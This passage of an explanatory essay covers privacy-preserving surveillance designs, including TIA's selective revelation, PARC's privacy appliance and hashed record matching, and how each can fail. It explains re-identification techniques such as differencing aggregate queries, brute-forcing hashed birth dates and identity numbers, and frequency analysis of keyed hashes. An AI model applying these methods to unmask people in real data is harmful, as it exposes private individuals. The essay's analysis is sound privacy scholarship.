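# Technical designs that let surveillance and AI analysis tools answer narrow questions without exposing whole datasets

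## The problem and the four designs

Privacy-preserving surveillance designs let an intelligence or police analyst get a specific answer from a large body of personal data without seeing the rest. Most of the ideas date from the years just after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A congressional inquiry found that American agencies had held relevant fragments of information before the attacks but had not put them together, and it recommended more data mining, meaning automated analysis of large datasets to find useful links or patterns. Opponents said the government was about to assemble a dossier on every American. In *Data Mining and Domestic Security*, the lawyer Taipale (2003) proposed building limits into the software during development so that courts and overseers could apply their usual controls to it.

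Four designs of this kind recur in the debate. Selective revelation shows an analyst masked or aggregate data first, and more identifying detail only as evidence or authorization grows. Anonymized entity resolution compares scrambled versions of different organizations' records to determine whether they describe the same person. Secure multiparty matching uses cryptography to let several parties learn which items their lists share and nothing else about the lists. An audit log records who searched what, when and for what stated reason. A log is tamper-evident if later changes or deletions would be detectable.

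### An airline and a watch list

Suppose an airline has a list of tomorrow's passengers and a security agency has a watch list of suspected terrorists. They want to know who appears on both lists. A computer could quickly find the matches if either side handed over its list, but neither wants to.

*Technologies That Can Protect Privacy as Information Is Shared to Combat Terrorism* (Dempsey and Rosenzweig, 2004) explains why neither side wants to hand over its data. James Dempsey ran the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and Paul Rosenzweig was a legal fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation, so the paper did not represent a single political camp. An agency that sends names to a company reveals whom it is investigating, and someone on the company's staff might tip off a target. A company that sends its customer file to the government exposes the lawful dealings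 of people whom nobody suspects. It also risks an outcry, as JetBlue had just discovered after sharing passenger information with the Defense Department, and customers who hear of it may start giving false details. Two agencies can have the same problem. The FBI would hesitate to give its watch list to the Department of Education, which would hesitate to give the FBI its student database.

In practice, the US government settled the airline case by regulation. After 2001, airlines held portions of the watch list and checked passengers against it themselves. Under the Transportation Security Administration's rule *Secure Flight Program* (2008), airlines now send the agency each passenger's full name, date of birth and gender, and the agency checks them against the list. It then tells the airline to issue a boarding pass, issue one marked for extra screening, or issue none until the passenger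 has resolved the matter at the airport.

The answer is narrow only for the airline, which receives an instruction, while the agency learns the name and birth date of everyone who flies. The change also did not keep the list entirely in government hands, although TSA (2008) had promoted it partly as a way to keep watch-list information confidential. Lyngaas and Muntean (2023), in *TSA investigating how some no-fly list data was exposed on internet*, reported that a hacker had found a 2019 copy, which included names and birth dates, on an unsecured server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional airline in Ohio.

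### Hashes, pseudonyms and guessing

Much of the work on this problem relies on the hash, a fixed-length code that a formula computes from a piece of data. Computing the code is easy, and there is no practical way to run the formula backwards. In an illustration that Dempsey and Rosenzweig give, the name Robert becomes 4ffe35db90d94c6041fb8ddf7b44df29, and it becomes exactly that for everyone who uses the same formula. So the airline and the agency can each hash their lists, compare the codes, and discuss only the people whose codes agree. (A single changed letter produces an unrelated code. That is a real nuisance with names transliterated from Arabic, and engineers have put a lot of effort into it.)

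Even if nobody can reverse a code, someone may be able to guess the input that produced it. There are fewer than a billion possible Social Security numbers, so anyone who knows the formula can hash them all, keep the results in a table, and look up the codes in the other side's file. Names are easier still, since an attacker can start with a phone book. Dempsey and Rosenzweig describe this attack and concede that hashing is "not entirely secure."

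Re-identification means working out whom a masked record describes, and guessing at hashes is only one way to do it. A travel record with no name on it may still identify someone if only one person flew that route that day and then made that connection. Lawyers and engineers therefore distinguish anonymous data from pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names and someone with additional information can still trace a code to a person. A lot of the data that officials call anonymized is really pseudonymized. Pseudonymization is sometimes intentional. Dempsey and Rosenzweig imagined a system in which analysts study readable transactions with the identities scrambled, and need both legal authority and the original data holder's knowledge to learn who is behind them.

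### Where each design acts

The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) contains a useful model of how intelligence data moves. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, US intelligence officials had asked the council whether software could make it easier to replace mass collection with targeted collection. In the model, the National Security Agency takes in signals, extracts and filters data from them, stores what is left, queries the store, and passes the resulting intelligence on. Five stages are enough to describe the handling of any personal data: somebody collects it, stores it, searches it, looks at what the search returned, and shares the result.

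The council's committee counted data as collected only once an agency had stored it for more than a few hours. It chose this definition because a modern fiber-optic cable mixes many people's traffic, and a machine has to inspect much of it to find the part the agency is looking for. Under this definition, software can examine a message that the agency never "collected."

Anonymized entity resolution applies at collection and storage, where the agency or a third party receives and stores codes instead of readable names. Secure multiparty matching applies during the search. The parties run a joint calculation while each keeps its own list, so no pooled copy exists. Selective revelation applies when a person looks at the results, and can let the search itself run over all the data. An audit log records both searching and viewing but does not block either by itself.

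These designs cover the sharing stage least. A log may record that a result went to another agency, but once the result is in that agency's database, the first agency's controls no longer apply to it.

A query is a search of data already held. Agencies and their overseers dispute which automated actions count as queries, though the definition seems clear when a person types in the search. The dispute matters because many legal limits take effect only when somebody makes a query. At the time of the National Research Council's study, for instance, NSA analysts could query the agency's store of domestic telephone records only on a reasonable, explainable suspicion that the target belonged to a foreign terrorist organization.

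The committee suggested controlling how an agency uses data it already holds, as an alternative to controlling what it collects, because no software can fully make up for records that nobody kept. If a man becomes a suspect today, for example, an agency can look up his calls from last year only if someone recorded them. This is a strong argument about what software can do, but the committee had not set out to judge whether the collection was worthwhile. Two other official review groups had looked at the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records and found it unjustified. Someone who agrees with them can accept all of the committee's technical points and still object to gathering the data.

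### Known people and unknown patterns

In the watch-list case, the agency already has a list of names and wants to learn something about those people. Dempsey and Rosenzweig call this a subject-based query and considered it clearly useful. They noted that a search of commercial and government databases would have located two of the September 11 hijackers while the government was urgently looking for them.

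A pattern-based query searches for people who fit a description of behavior. Dempsey and Rosenzweig outline how analysts might develop one. One team plays the terrorists and leaves a trail of artificial transactions, such as getting driver's licenses, boarding planes and buying goods. A separate team then tries to write searches that pick out this trail from a large amount of innocent activity. Dempsey and Rosenzweig called the method highly speculative and did not say whether it would work.

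The choice of design depends heavily on this difference. Someone with a name can hash it and compare it with other hashes without exposing the people who do not match. Someone with only a pattern has nothing to hash, so a program has to go through everybody's transactions, and the design has to protect people by hiding their identities. Taipale later described this aim in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* as separating knowledge of behavior from knowledge of identity. Selective revelation suits this case. In *Privacy-Preserving Surveillance Using Selective Revelation*, the computer scientist Sweeney (2005) presented it as a sliding scale, with anonymous data in normal operation and more identifiable data as the system detects suspicious behavior.

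Some searches fall in between. In contact chaining, one of the uses that intelligence officials described to the National Research Council, an analyst starts with a target, finds everyone the target communicated with, and may then find everyone those people communicated with. The search can therefore reach a great many people whom nobody suspected of anything.

Congress put the distinction into law in 2007. The U.S. Code's *§ 2000ee–3* requires agencies to report their data mining to Congress, but defines data mining as pattern-based analysis that is "not subject-based," so agencies don't have to report searches that start from someone's name. According to CyberScoop, the law has no enforcement authority, so agencies face no consequences for failing to publish a report. The lack of enforcement has become more pressing. The *Data Mining Whitepaper* (2025), from the advocacy group Electronic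 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warned of reported federal plans to build and mine a massive central repository of personal data. It called the plans a revival of Total Information Awareness, the Pentagon research program that set off much of the original argument in 2002.

### Whom a design guards against

A privacy design can be excellent against one kind of abuser and useless against another. People often overlook this when they argue about whether a system is "protected".

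Outsiders are the obvious danger. In 2002, thieves took the health information and Social Security numbers of more than 500,000 military personnel, retirees and relatives from a Defense Department contractor, a case that Dempsey and Rosenzweig cite. Holding less data, in fewer places and in scrambled form, helps protect against theft.

Analysts with valid passwords can also misuse data. Between 1994 and 2000, a Los Angeles police officer searched the department's computers for information on celebrities and on an ex-girlfriend, whom he then stalked. Misuse can also go beyond one person's private motives. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed the government to collect foreigners' messages abroad without a warrant, which also captured Americans' messages. The FBI has admitted improperly searching this material for people involved in the Capitol riot of January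 6, 2021, and for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Dempsey and Rosenzweig argued for audit logs because scrambling data does not stop authorized users from searching it for unauthorized purposes. The logs work by deterrence, so they depend on someone reading them and acting on what they find.

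The institution holding the data may also decide, with all the required approvals, to use it for something new. The airline case is now an example. In 2008, TSA assured the public that it was collecting passenger details "only for watch list matching purposes." In July 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) released an agreement, signed in May 2025, under which TSA shares passenger data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which stores the data in its own repository. The agreement cites the Secure Flight rule as its legal basis. States Newsroom's *TSA shares passengers’ personal information with immigration enforcement, documents show* (2026) contrasts the agreement with what TSA's acting head told a House committee in January 2026, "We don't send the information to ICE, we help ICE check against information."

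The testimony describes a narrow match, but the agreement describes a transfer. It is hard to tell which is closer to daily practice because the government blacked out nearly all of the appendices that list the shared data. In a letter to both agencies, members of Congress Ramirez, Tlaib and colleagues (2026) cited a Reuters report that TSA had shared information on more than 31,000 travelers, leading to more than 800 arrests, and asked whether ICE requests data on particular people or receives it in bulk. That is a tiny share of the people who fly in the United States in a year, which suggests some selection, but the sharing still put those travelers' details in a second agency's files.

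A better design would have partly prevented this. If TSA had learned only which passengers were on the watch list, it would have had no general passenger file to share. But a matching procedure works on any list, so an agency that controls the input can replace a list of suspected terrorists with a list of people who have overstayed their visas. Preventing that requires someone outside the agency who can see the input and has the power to refuse it. Outsiders can seldom see it. The National Research Council found NSA's auditing thorough, but because the queries are usually highly classified, the public had to take the agency's word for it.

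Surveillance can harm people even when nobody abuses it. After September 11 the authorities arrested a man with an Arab name because he had obtained a driver's license within minutes of one of the hijackers, at the same office. They had identified the man correctly but drew the wrong inference from the coincidence. Even a perfectly private match will reproduce any errors in a watch list, and Dempsey and Rosenzweig, though enthusiastic about hashing, considered the quality of the lists a major unresolved issue.

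Two questions remain. The first is whether these limits held when agencies and police forces built them and worked under them. The second is whether any of the four designs could constrain AI analysis tools, which can read and link entire datasets themselves. All four designs date from a time when software searched and people read, and selective revelation in particular is based on the assumption that protection is needed at the moment a person looks at the data.

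## Total Information Awareness and selective revelation, 2002 to 2005

In January 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. The office's central project was Total Information Awareness (TIA), which aimed to find terrorists nobody had yet identified. Poindexter reasoned that people planning an attack have to travel and to buy, rent and apply for things, and that all of this leaves records.

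DARPA hoped software would detect combinations of actions like those of the September 11 hijackers in time to prevent an attack, even though each action could be innocent. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the hijackers had taken flying lessons with an interest in level flight but not in takeoff or landing, bought one-way tickets late and with cash, and received foreign deposits in their bank accounts. Telephone records connected them to one another.

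DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes the kind of pattern-based search that Dempsey and Rosenzweig considered speculative. Experts would imagine possible attacks, and analysts would look for matching transactions in any databases they could legally use. DARPA asked for about $54 million over three years for TIA, with separate budgets for the component technologies. It told Congress that its tests so far had used only lawfully obtained intelligence and invented transactions by imaginary people.

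Many Americans concluded that the government was going to put their records into one enormous database. DARPA denied this, saying the tools would leave data with whoever held it and extract only what matched a specific query. Popp and Poindexter, the program's former managers, were still making this case in *Countering Terrorism through Information and Privacy Protection Technologies* (2006), where they wrote of punching holes in the walls between databases instead of tearing the walls down. The public's mistake was understandable, because Poindexter had said in August 2002 that the relevant information must go into "large-scale repositories," and a TIA component called Genisys aimed to let analysts search many separate databases as if they were one.

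The distinction between searching separate databases and pooling them matters less than DARPA suggested. Keeping them separate is a real gain in security because there is no pooled copy to steal. But an analyst who can query a hundred databases at once can learn as much about a person as one who holds copies of all hundred. Such a tool takes away what DARPA's own report called the "practical obscurity" that people enjoy because the records about them are scattered.

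### The *Security with Privacy* study

TIA's managers understood that their approach had major consequences for privacy, and they made technical remedies part of the research. In 2002 a group advising DARPA studied the problem under the title *Security with Privacy*. J. D. Tygar, a computer scientist at Berkeley, chaired the group, and the other members chose to remain anonymous. *Privacy in Sensor Webs and Distributed Information Systems* (Tygar 2002) set out the main proposals.

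Tygar listed financial, travel, medical, housing, education and veterinary records among those TIA might draw on. He neither endorsed nor criticized the program, but he thought it unrealistic to expect the government to do without techniques that companies such as the data broker Acxiom already used. He also thought better privacy controls would help intelligence work, because officials confused by privacy law sometimes did not use information they were entitled to.

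The group's main idea was selective revelation, in which each disclosure to an analyst has to justify the next. In Tygar's example, an analyst asks whether anyone has recently bought unusual quantities of certain chemicals and also rented a large truck. The system answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, the analyst takes it to a judge "or other appropriate body" and asks to learn the person's name.

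The group also wanted tamper-evident audit logs and better software for processing rules. Processing the rules is difficult because American law protects video rentals differently from airline tickets, and information about Americans differently from information about foreigners, so every piece of data needs a label showing which rules apply. The software must also label any results it derives from the data. Copying the strictest label onto every result would restrict totals and averages that are often harmless, and would miss the sensitive information that sometimes emerges when two harmless facts are combined. Tygar admitted that labeling had been "a spectacular failure" in an earlier Defense Department security standard. He expected it to work better as advice, for example in a "privacy toolbar" that showed analysts which restriction they had run into and how to apply for access.

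Tygar also pointed out that people change their behavior once they know what the watchers are looking for, a problem his proposals did not solve. After September 11, the authorities searched the first passengers to board a plane more often than the rest, so seasoned travelers tried to board tenth instead of first. If enough people evade a surveillance system this way, analysts will want to dig deeper into private data, and Tygar feared a spiral that would leave everyone with much less privacy.

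### The privacy appliance

On April 10, 2003, the Air Force Research Laboratory awarded the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a Xerox subsidiary, a 42-month contract worth more than $3.5 million, according to Nextgov's *DARPA funds TIA privacy study* (2003). DARPA funded the contract. It planned to spend a total of $13.8 million on privacy technology from 2003 through 2005, about a quarter of what it wanted for TIA itself. At PARC, the computer scientist Teresa Lunt led a team that set out to build a "privacy appliance," hardware and software that would stand between the analyst and the data.

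Applied to Tygar's question about chemicals and trucks, the design would have worked roughly like this:

1. The analyst sends the question to an appliance and never connects to a database directly. The chemical supplier and the truck rental company each have an appliance in front of their own records.
2. The appliance checks the analyst's role against its access rules. By default, an analyst gets no names, addresses or Social Security numbers.
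3. Because the question involves two companies, it also passes through another appliance, which a trusted independent organization manages. Software behind the barrier has to match chemical buyers with truck renters, and it needs their identities to do so.
4. Before releasing an answer, the system considers whether that answer, together with what the analyst already knows, would point to an individual. DARPA described this as metering. Once an analyst passes a preset "knowledge threshold," the information stops.
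5. To learn more, the analyst has to justify the request to an outside authority. Names require a legal mandate equivalent to a search warrant, and even then the analyst sees only a limited set of records. A permanent log records what the analyst has looked at.

Two databases can each release information that is safe by itself but can expose someone when combined. The extra appliance in step 3 deals with this problem, which is known in statistics.

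It was less clear who would run the main appliances. DARPA told Congress only that "some appropriate oversight authority" would control them. In InformationWeek's *Putting Controls On Fed's Automated Intelligence Gathering*, Lunt said that the companies holding the data could manage the appliances themselves. This mattered because whoever ran an appliance could decide where the threshold lay. In Route Fifty's *Cyber Eye* (2003), columnist William Jackson liked the appliance but was little reassured by safeguards controlled by TIA's planners. DARPA promised that the public would be able to see the details of how the appliance operated.

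The warrant in step 5 is a bigger problem. A judge considering an ordinary warrant hears evidence about a particular person or place, but here the evidence would be that somebody fits a pattern. David Sobel, general counsel of EPIC, objected that court-ordered surveillance for a crime nobody had committed was "completely alien to our judicial system."

The strength of a match as evidence depends on how many innocent people also match. A pattern that wrongly picked out one person in 100,000 would flag 2,900 people in a country of 290 million, and a judge would have to unmask all of them or find some other way to choose. DARPA said in May 2003 that it was just beginning to test for false alarms and had no results yet.

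### Combining harmless answers

Step 4 was the hardest part to build. Suppose a truck rental company gives an analyst counts of its customers but withholds any count below ten. The analyst asks how many customers of one branch paid cash last month, and the answer is 12. The analyst also knows that a customer named Hale was born on March 4, 1961, and that no other customer of the branch has that birthday. The analyst then asks for the same count without anyone born on that date, and the answer is 11, which reveals that Hale paid cash.

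The analyst can subtract 11 from 12 and learn that Hale paid cash, even though both answers are above the limit and neither question contains a name. If the second answer had also been 12, the analyst would have learned that Hale did not pay cash. Raising the limit does not help, because the analyst could learn the same thing from answers of 1,200 and 1,199.

Yes-or-no answers are no safer. Suppose exactly one person in the country has bought the chemicals and rented the truck. The analyst asks whether that person lives east of the Mississippi, then whether the person is over 40, and so on. If each answer halves the number of people left, 29 questions are enough to identify one person among 290 million.

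Researchers had studied this problem long before PARC took it on. Lipton and Wong (1984), in *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems*, wrote that most earlier research on inference had studied how people could deduce individual records from statistical totals. They added that users may also draw on expert or common knowledge about a population. The analyst used such knowledge to catch Hale, and no appliance can fully account for what an analyst already knows.

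One defense is to keep a record of past questions and refuse any new one that differs from an old one by only a few people. PARC's metering works this way. It has to cover all analysts together, because otherwise two colleagues could ask one question each and combine the answers. But then one analyst's idle question may block another's urgent one. If the appliance refuses only when the two counts differ, the refusal reveals that Hale paid cash. It therefore has to decide whether to refuse without using the true answer, which means refusing more often.

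Keeping a record of past questions also exposes the agency. A truck company that ran such a box could see whom the analysts were asking about, and agencies are unwilling to share watch lists because of the same kind of leak. *Private Inference Control*, a 2004 paper by Woodruff and PARC team member Staddon, proposed a cryptographic procedure in which the database blocks dangerous combinations of questions without learning what the user is retrieving. The paper showed that the extra work and communication could be close to the theoretical minimum. In theory, then, a system could protect both the people in the database and the secrecy of the investigation.

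Another defense is to add a small random error to every count. Counts of 12 and 11 might come back as 14 and 10, and the analyst would learn very little from the difference. But an analyst who could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers would cut the typical error to a tenth of its size, so the system also has to limit repetition. Being off by two doesn't matter to a health researcher working with thousands of cases, but it does to someone looking for a single rented truck.

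A third approach, k-anonymity, makes records less precise until each person in them is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. An exact birthday might become a decade, and a street address a region. Sweeney developed this method, and PARC's researchers also referred to it. The National Research Council complained that neither Sweeney nor PARC explained in much detail how it would work for counterterrorism or what an analyst could still do with the less precise data. The council added that no such method helps once an authorized user requests the exact, linked records.

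All of these defenses work best for questions about large groups, but TIA was looking for very small ones. A design that hides any result describing only a few people will tend to hide the results analysts most want. Selective revelation therefore depends heavily on the later steps, in which someone decides whether to reveal what was hidden.

### Sweeney's sliding scale

PARC left that decision to something like a court. Sweeney proposed to let software make it.

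Sweeney's design follows the way a police officer gets a search warrant. The officer brings a judge facts, sometimes from an informant, and the judge asks how the source knows them and whether the source is believable. In the design, a data-mining algorithm replaces the officer and the data sources replace the informant. Contracts with the original data collectors and a policy written into software replace the judge. The policy matches how identifiable the data is to the state of the investigation.

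In normal operation, the algorithm receives provably anonymous data. When it detects unusual activity, the system releases de-identified data about the related cases, which contains no names but is not provably anonymous. The status can then rise to suspicious activity, a suspected problem and finally a detected problem. The system releases more identifiable data at each stage, and explicit identities at the last. To build such a system, engineers first list the algorithms they want to use and anonymize the data. They then have to prove that the algorithms still work on the anonymized data, and decide which laws and test results permit each further release.

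Sweeney described a working example for detecting bioterrorism. Hospitals, physicians and laboratories supplied anonymized medical data to a public health agency, which watched for unusual numbers of respiratory cases. The detection algorithm, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, worked as well on this data as on unprotected data. If evidence of an outbreak emerged, public health law allowed the agency to receive patients' full identities.

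This is good evidence that selective revelation can work for disease outbreaks, but weak evidence that it could work for TIA. An outbreak shows up as a rise in the number of cases, which an algorithm can detect almost as well in anonymized data. A terrorist plot may show up only when software links a purchase in one database to a rental in another, and it needs identities to do that. Health officials also already had a legal way to get from a suspicious count to a patient's name, while the equivalent for patterns in shopping records was still in dispute.

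Sweeney claimed that the software could perform the judge's role. But a judge decides whether the evidence justifies an intrusion, while Sweeney's policy is based on the minimum information that the algorithm needs, given reliable knowledge. An algorithm may have a greater need for identities when its evidence is poor. The software's strictness depends on thresholds that somebody has set in advance, and it will apply a careless threshold to everyone.

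Sweeney's method has a reasonable defense. Sweeney recommended it particularly for databases that no law restricted, where there would often be no judge at all without an automated one. Software can also give graded answers, while judges usually just grant or refuse a warrant. Sweeney acknowledged that the method did nothing to stop anyone from building the databases.

### The dispute in eWeek

In the summer of 2003, Cameron Sturdevant, a senior analyst at the trade magazine *eWeek*, opened an argument there about PARC's appliance with *Privacy Appliance is Anything But* (2003). Sturdevant called the name Orwellian and said the device would allow "fishing expeditions," in which the government would search company records in response to invented scenarios, when no legal action was under way. Sturdevant also warned that companies would lose their customers' trust and that officials who moved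 between government and corporate boardrooms might see a competitor's data.

Sturdevant made a more careful case in eWeek's *Pull the Plug on Privacy Appliances* (2003), acknowledging that the appliance would keep names out and that logs would discourage searches for particular people. But the column argued that nearly all of the searched transactions would be lawful business and that companies protected these records poorly. Sturdevant quoted the privacy statement of Microsoft's MSN, which allowed disclosure of personal information whenever the company believed in good faith that the law required it. Some newer subpoenas did not need a judge's signature.

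PARC's president replied a week later in *Privacy Appliance Is OK* (Bernstein, 2003), writing that data owners would own and operate the appliance and decide what access, if any, to allow the government. The appliance would still block inappropriate disclosures if a company allowed too much access. An independent body would filter queries that covered several sources, and analysts would need the equivalent of a warrant to see identities. Bernstein said PARC was studying how to protect people if the government gained access to private data, and that Congress and the public had to decide whether the government should have that access.

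Bernstein was right that, for any given level of access, the appliance could only reduce what analysts saw. But Sturdevant was also right to describe a fishing expedition, because a pattern query starts without a suspect and searches everyone's records, and the warrant comes only after the search has found something. Bernstein's assurance about data owners was also weaker than it looked, since a company's control over its data ends when it receives a valid subpoena. The main disagreement was political. Sturdevant expected that a tool for making searches safer would make them routine, while PARC expected the searches to happen with or without it.

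### How Congress ended the program

Congress had begun to restrict TIA before DARPA hired PARC. In January 2003, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), it passed a measure by Senator Ron Wyden that banned the use of TIA against Americans. The measure also halted further work unless DARPA explained the program and its likely effect on privacy within 90 days. DARPA delivered its report on May 20. It also renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, saying the old name, Total Information Awareness, had given some people the impression of a system for compiling dossiers on citizens.

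The report summarized the case for building privacy limits into software: "'thou shalt not' is good, but 'thou cannot' is better." Taipale relied on the same idea in arguing that the research should go ahead under supervision, so that engineers could build in limits during development. The software would reveal information in stages, apply rules to it, and reliably record who did what.

Congress used the defense appropriations act for fiscal 2004, which became law on September 30, 2003, to bar any spending on TIA or its DARPA components. PARC's first milestone, a set of privacy algorithms, was due that month.

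But the act made an exception for "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence," which it described in a classified annex. The government could deploy these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens. The National Research Council, relying on a 2006 report in *National Journal*, wrote that much of TIA's research then moved to a group that built technology mainly for the National Security Agency. Key projects got new names and kept their funding, often under the same contracts.

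The privacy research did not get the same treatment. The council called PARC's project "an attendant casualty" of the vote and found that no prototype of the appliance had become public. The surviving work was largely written. In *Protecting the Privacy of Individuals in Terrorist Tracking Applications*, Golle, Thornton and colleagues (2005) reported to the Pentagon on a proposed solution that combined inference controls, access controls and permanent logs.

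Taipale called the defunding a likely "pyrrhic victory" for civil liberties, because similar projects continued across the government where outsiders could not easily review them. The council largely agreed, arguing that Congress had driven the Pentagon's data mining out of public sight, cut off the research on protections and weakened the debate about limits.

The record supports that criticism, but it does not show that keeping TIA would have produced a working appliance. PARC had worked on it for less than six months, and nobody had solved the conflict between hiding small groups and finding them. Congress could also have ended TIA and paid for the privacy research separately. Sweeney viewed the outcome more favorably, recalling on the web page *Surveillance* that Senator Russ Feingold had proposed a wider moratorium on DARPA's data mining work and that Congress's narrower response spared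 computer science a serious loss of funding.

In December 2003 the Pentagon's inspector general concluded that TIA's technology could prove valuable but that DARPA could have done more to minimize the risk of abuse, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon failed to study privacy issues in data-mining effort, IG says* (2004). Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had told an outside advisory committee on TIA to continue its work after the program ended. Committee member John Marsh called TIA "just the tip of the iceberg," as quoted in Government Executive's *Pentagon panelists want to study entire privacy 'iceberg'* (2003).

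In its 2008 assessment, the National Research Council went beyond privacy engineering and said that officials should first test rigorously whether a surveillance technology works. It noted that nobody had published the results of TIA's planned evaluations. Popp and Poindexter had described some experiments in 2006. In one, software sorted detainees at Guantanamo Bay by how closely they resembled known terrorists, and analysts told Popp and Poindexter that it had wrongly labeled no one a likely terrorist. But officials at Guantanamo had decided which detainees counted as terrorists, so the test measured agreement with those officials. The test also involved people already in custody, and Popp and Poindexter classed it as a subject-based search, so it could not show that software could find unknown plotters among millions of ordinary shoppers.

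The council also thought that obeying the law was too low a standard. American law placed few restrictions on government access to business records, so a program could comply and still assemble an intrusive picture of someone's life. The council acknowledged that Poindexter had taken notable steps on privacy technology, but said he needed a broader analysis of the policy questions before the research seriously began. By 2008, the operators of MATRIX, a data system that state police used, and of other data warehouses had continued to cite selective revelation as a protection, without a research program to support the claim.

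## Matching people on hashed records, 2003 to today

PARC's privacy appliance needed people's identities to link records from different companies. Jeff Jonas, a software entrepreneur in Las Vegas, thought hashes would work instead. In 2003, the year Congress ended Total Information Awareness, he proposed ANNA, a method for linking different organizations' records about a person without the organizations sharing names.

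The idea came out of the casino business. Jonas founded Systems Research and Development in 1983 to sell software that identified people and worked out who their friends were (Greene, 2006, *Blindfolding Big Brother*). The company moved to Las Vegas in the early 1990s and wrote security software that casinos used to weed out scammers. Datamation reported that the government became a customer next, followed by financial firms. IBM bought the company in January 2005 and released ANNA that May as DB2 Anonymous Resolution.

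### The watch list in codes

Ordinary matching software handles messy data by comparing spellings. It can treat Bill and William as the same name, or allow for two swapped digits in a birth date. This doesn't work after hashing, because nearly identical inputs produce unrelated codes. ANNA therefore accounted for these variations before hashing.

Take the airline and the security agency again. Entry 58 on the agency's watch list is William O'Hara, born June 9, 1968. Booking 2207 at the airline is for "OHARA/BILL MR," with the birth date 06/09/68. The match would go roughly like this:

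1. Each side cleans its own records on its own computers. It strips out titles and punctuation and writes every date the same way. Both sides now have the surname OHARA and the date 1968-06-09, but one has WILLIAM and the other has BILL.
2. The software adds other forms that each name might take. The airline's BILL OHARA brings in WILLIAM OHARA, WILL OHARA and BILLY OHARA.
3. Each side hashes every value separately, so a record becomes a set of codes. Suppose WILLIAM OHARA becomes c81f and the birth date becomes 07be. (Real codes are much longer.)
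4. Whoever does the matching receives both collections of codes and looks for records that have enough codes in common. Entry 58 and booking 2207 both contain c81f and 07be.
5. The matcher returns a pointer, which tells the agency that its entry 58 corresponds to the airline's booking 2207. To learn anything else, the agency has to ask the airline for that booking, under whatever legal authority it has.

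The matcher never handles a readable name, and the agency, unlike TSA under Secure Flight, learns nothing about the passengers who did not match. Jonas told Datamation that people usually shared data by encrypting it for sending and decrypting it for use. He said that with this method, which he called "kind of like shredding it on both sides," nobody ever decrypted the data.

The drawback is that the software has to list the right variants in advance. If the airline's clerk typed OHARRA and the software did not list OHARA as an alternative, the name codes will not match, and nobody can spot the near miss from the codes. Listing more variants helps, but it also produces more false matches.

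Sweeney (2005), in *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Watchlist*, discussed false matches and a second problem, described below, and wrote that nobody had solved either. In a poster making the same argument, *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Watchlist Solution*, Sweeney blamed Soundex, the name-matching method then in use. This old formula keeps a name's first letter, drops the vowels and a few other letters, and turns the consonants that follow into three digits. Powers, Pierce and Price all become P620. Lee and Leigh sound identical but become L000 and L200, and Carr and Karr never match because they start with different letters. Sweeney headed this part of the poster "Why Ted Kennedy can't fly," after the senator whom airline staff had repeatedly stopped because a similar name was on a list.

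False matches are worse in one respect when records are hashed, because the agency has to unmask the passenger to discover the mistake, and so every false match exposes an innocent person's booking. If the records were readable, an official could often see at a glance that a passenger was the wrong Mr. Price.

### Guessing what was hashed

Dempsey and Rosenzweig had warned about guessing, and hashing does little to prevent it for the kinds of data that matching relies on. There are only about 36,500 possible birth dates in a century, and a single good graphics card can now compute more than ten billion hashes a second with common formulas. The table uses that speed.

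| What was hashed | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 36,500 | 4 millionths of a second |
| Nine-digit identity number | 1 billion | a tenth of a second |
| Number and birth date together, in one code | 36.5 trillion | about an hour |
| Birth date plus a secret 256-bit key | more than 10 to the power 77 | longer than the age of the universe |

Slower machines do not change the conclusion. At a million hashes a second, the billion identity numbers take 17 minutes.

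Putting several fields into one code, as in the third row, has two problems. A single typing error in any field spoils the match. An attacker also doesn't need to try all 36.5 trillion combinations, because most of them belong to nobody. Someone with a stolen or purchased file of the actual American population has about 340 million people to try, which takes a fraction of a second.

A secret key protects the codes from a thief who steals the files without it. Before hashing, each side attaches the same long random number to every value, and anyone who does not know that number cannot test guesses against the codes. But the airline and the agency must use the same key, or their codes for William O'Hara would differ, so the airline could still hash a phone book with the key and read the watch list from the agency's codes. The two sides therefore cannot safely swap files, and need a third party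 to compare the codes without knowing the key.

*Discovery Without Disclosure* (Jonas, 2019) describes such an arrangement, in which the parties send their codes to a neutral third party that can hash them again for extra protection. If the second hash uses its own key, codes stolen from the third party are useless even to the airline. If it only repeats a public formula, an attacker can repeat it too, and the attack takes a fifth of a second instead of a tenth.

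Even then, an employee of the third party who secretly worked with the airline could undo the protection. The airline could also put the whole phone book on its passenger list and see which entries produced a match, if it received the pointers too. Sending pointers only to the agency prevents that. (Cryptographers have since developed matching methods that need neither shared hashes nor a trusted third party.)

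Hashing with a key also preserves patterns, because identical inputs still produce identical codes. In a large file of American customers where each surname has its own code, the most common code probably stands for Smith, and anyone with a census table of surnames can guess some of the others by comparing frequencies.

### Trails

Sweeney's other objection applies even if no one breaks the hash. The poster illustrates it with Sweeney's earlier work with Bradley Malin on people who visit websites. Four people have bought things on some of four sites, so those sites have their names. Each site also logs its visitors' internet addresses without names. The poster identifies the people and addresses only by their patterns, so the names below are invented.

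| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann bought | yes | yes | | |
| Ben bought | yes | | yes | |
| Cal bought | | yes | | yes |
| Dee bought | yes | yes | | yes |
| Address 1 visited | yes | yes | yes | |
| Address 2 visited | yes | | yes | yes |
| Address 3 visited | yes | yes | | yes |
| Address 4 visited | | yes | yes | yes |

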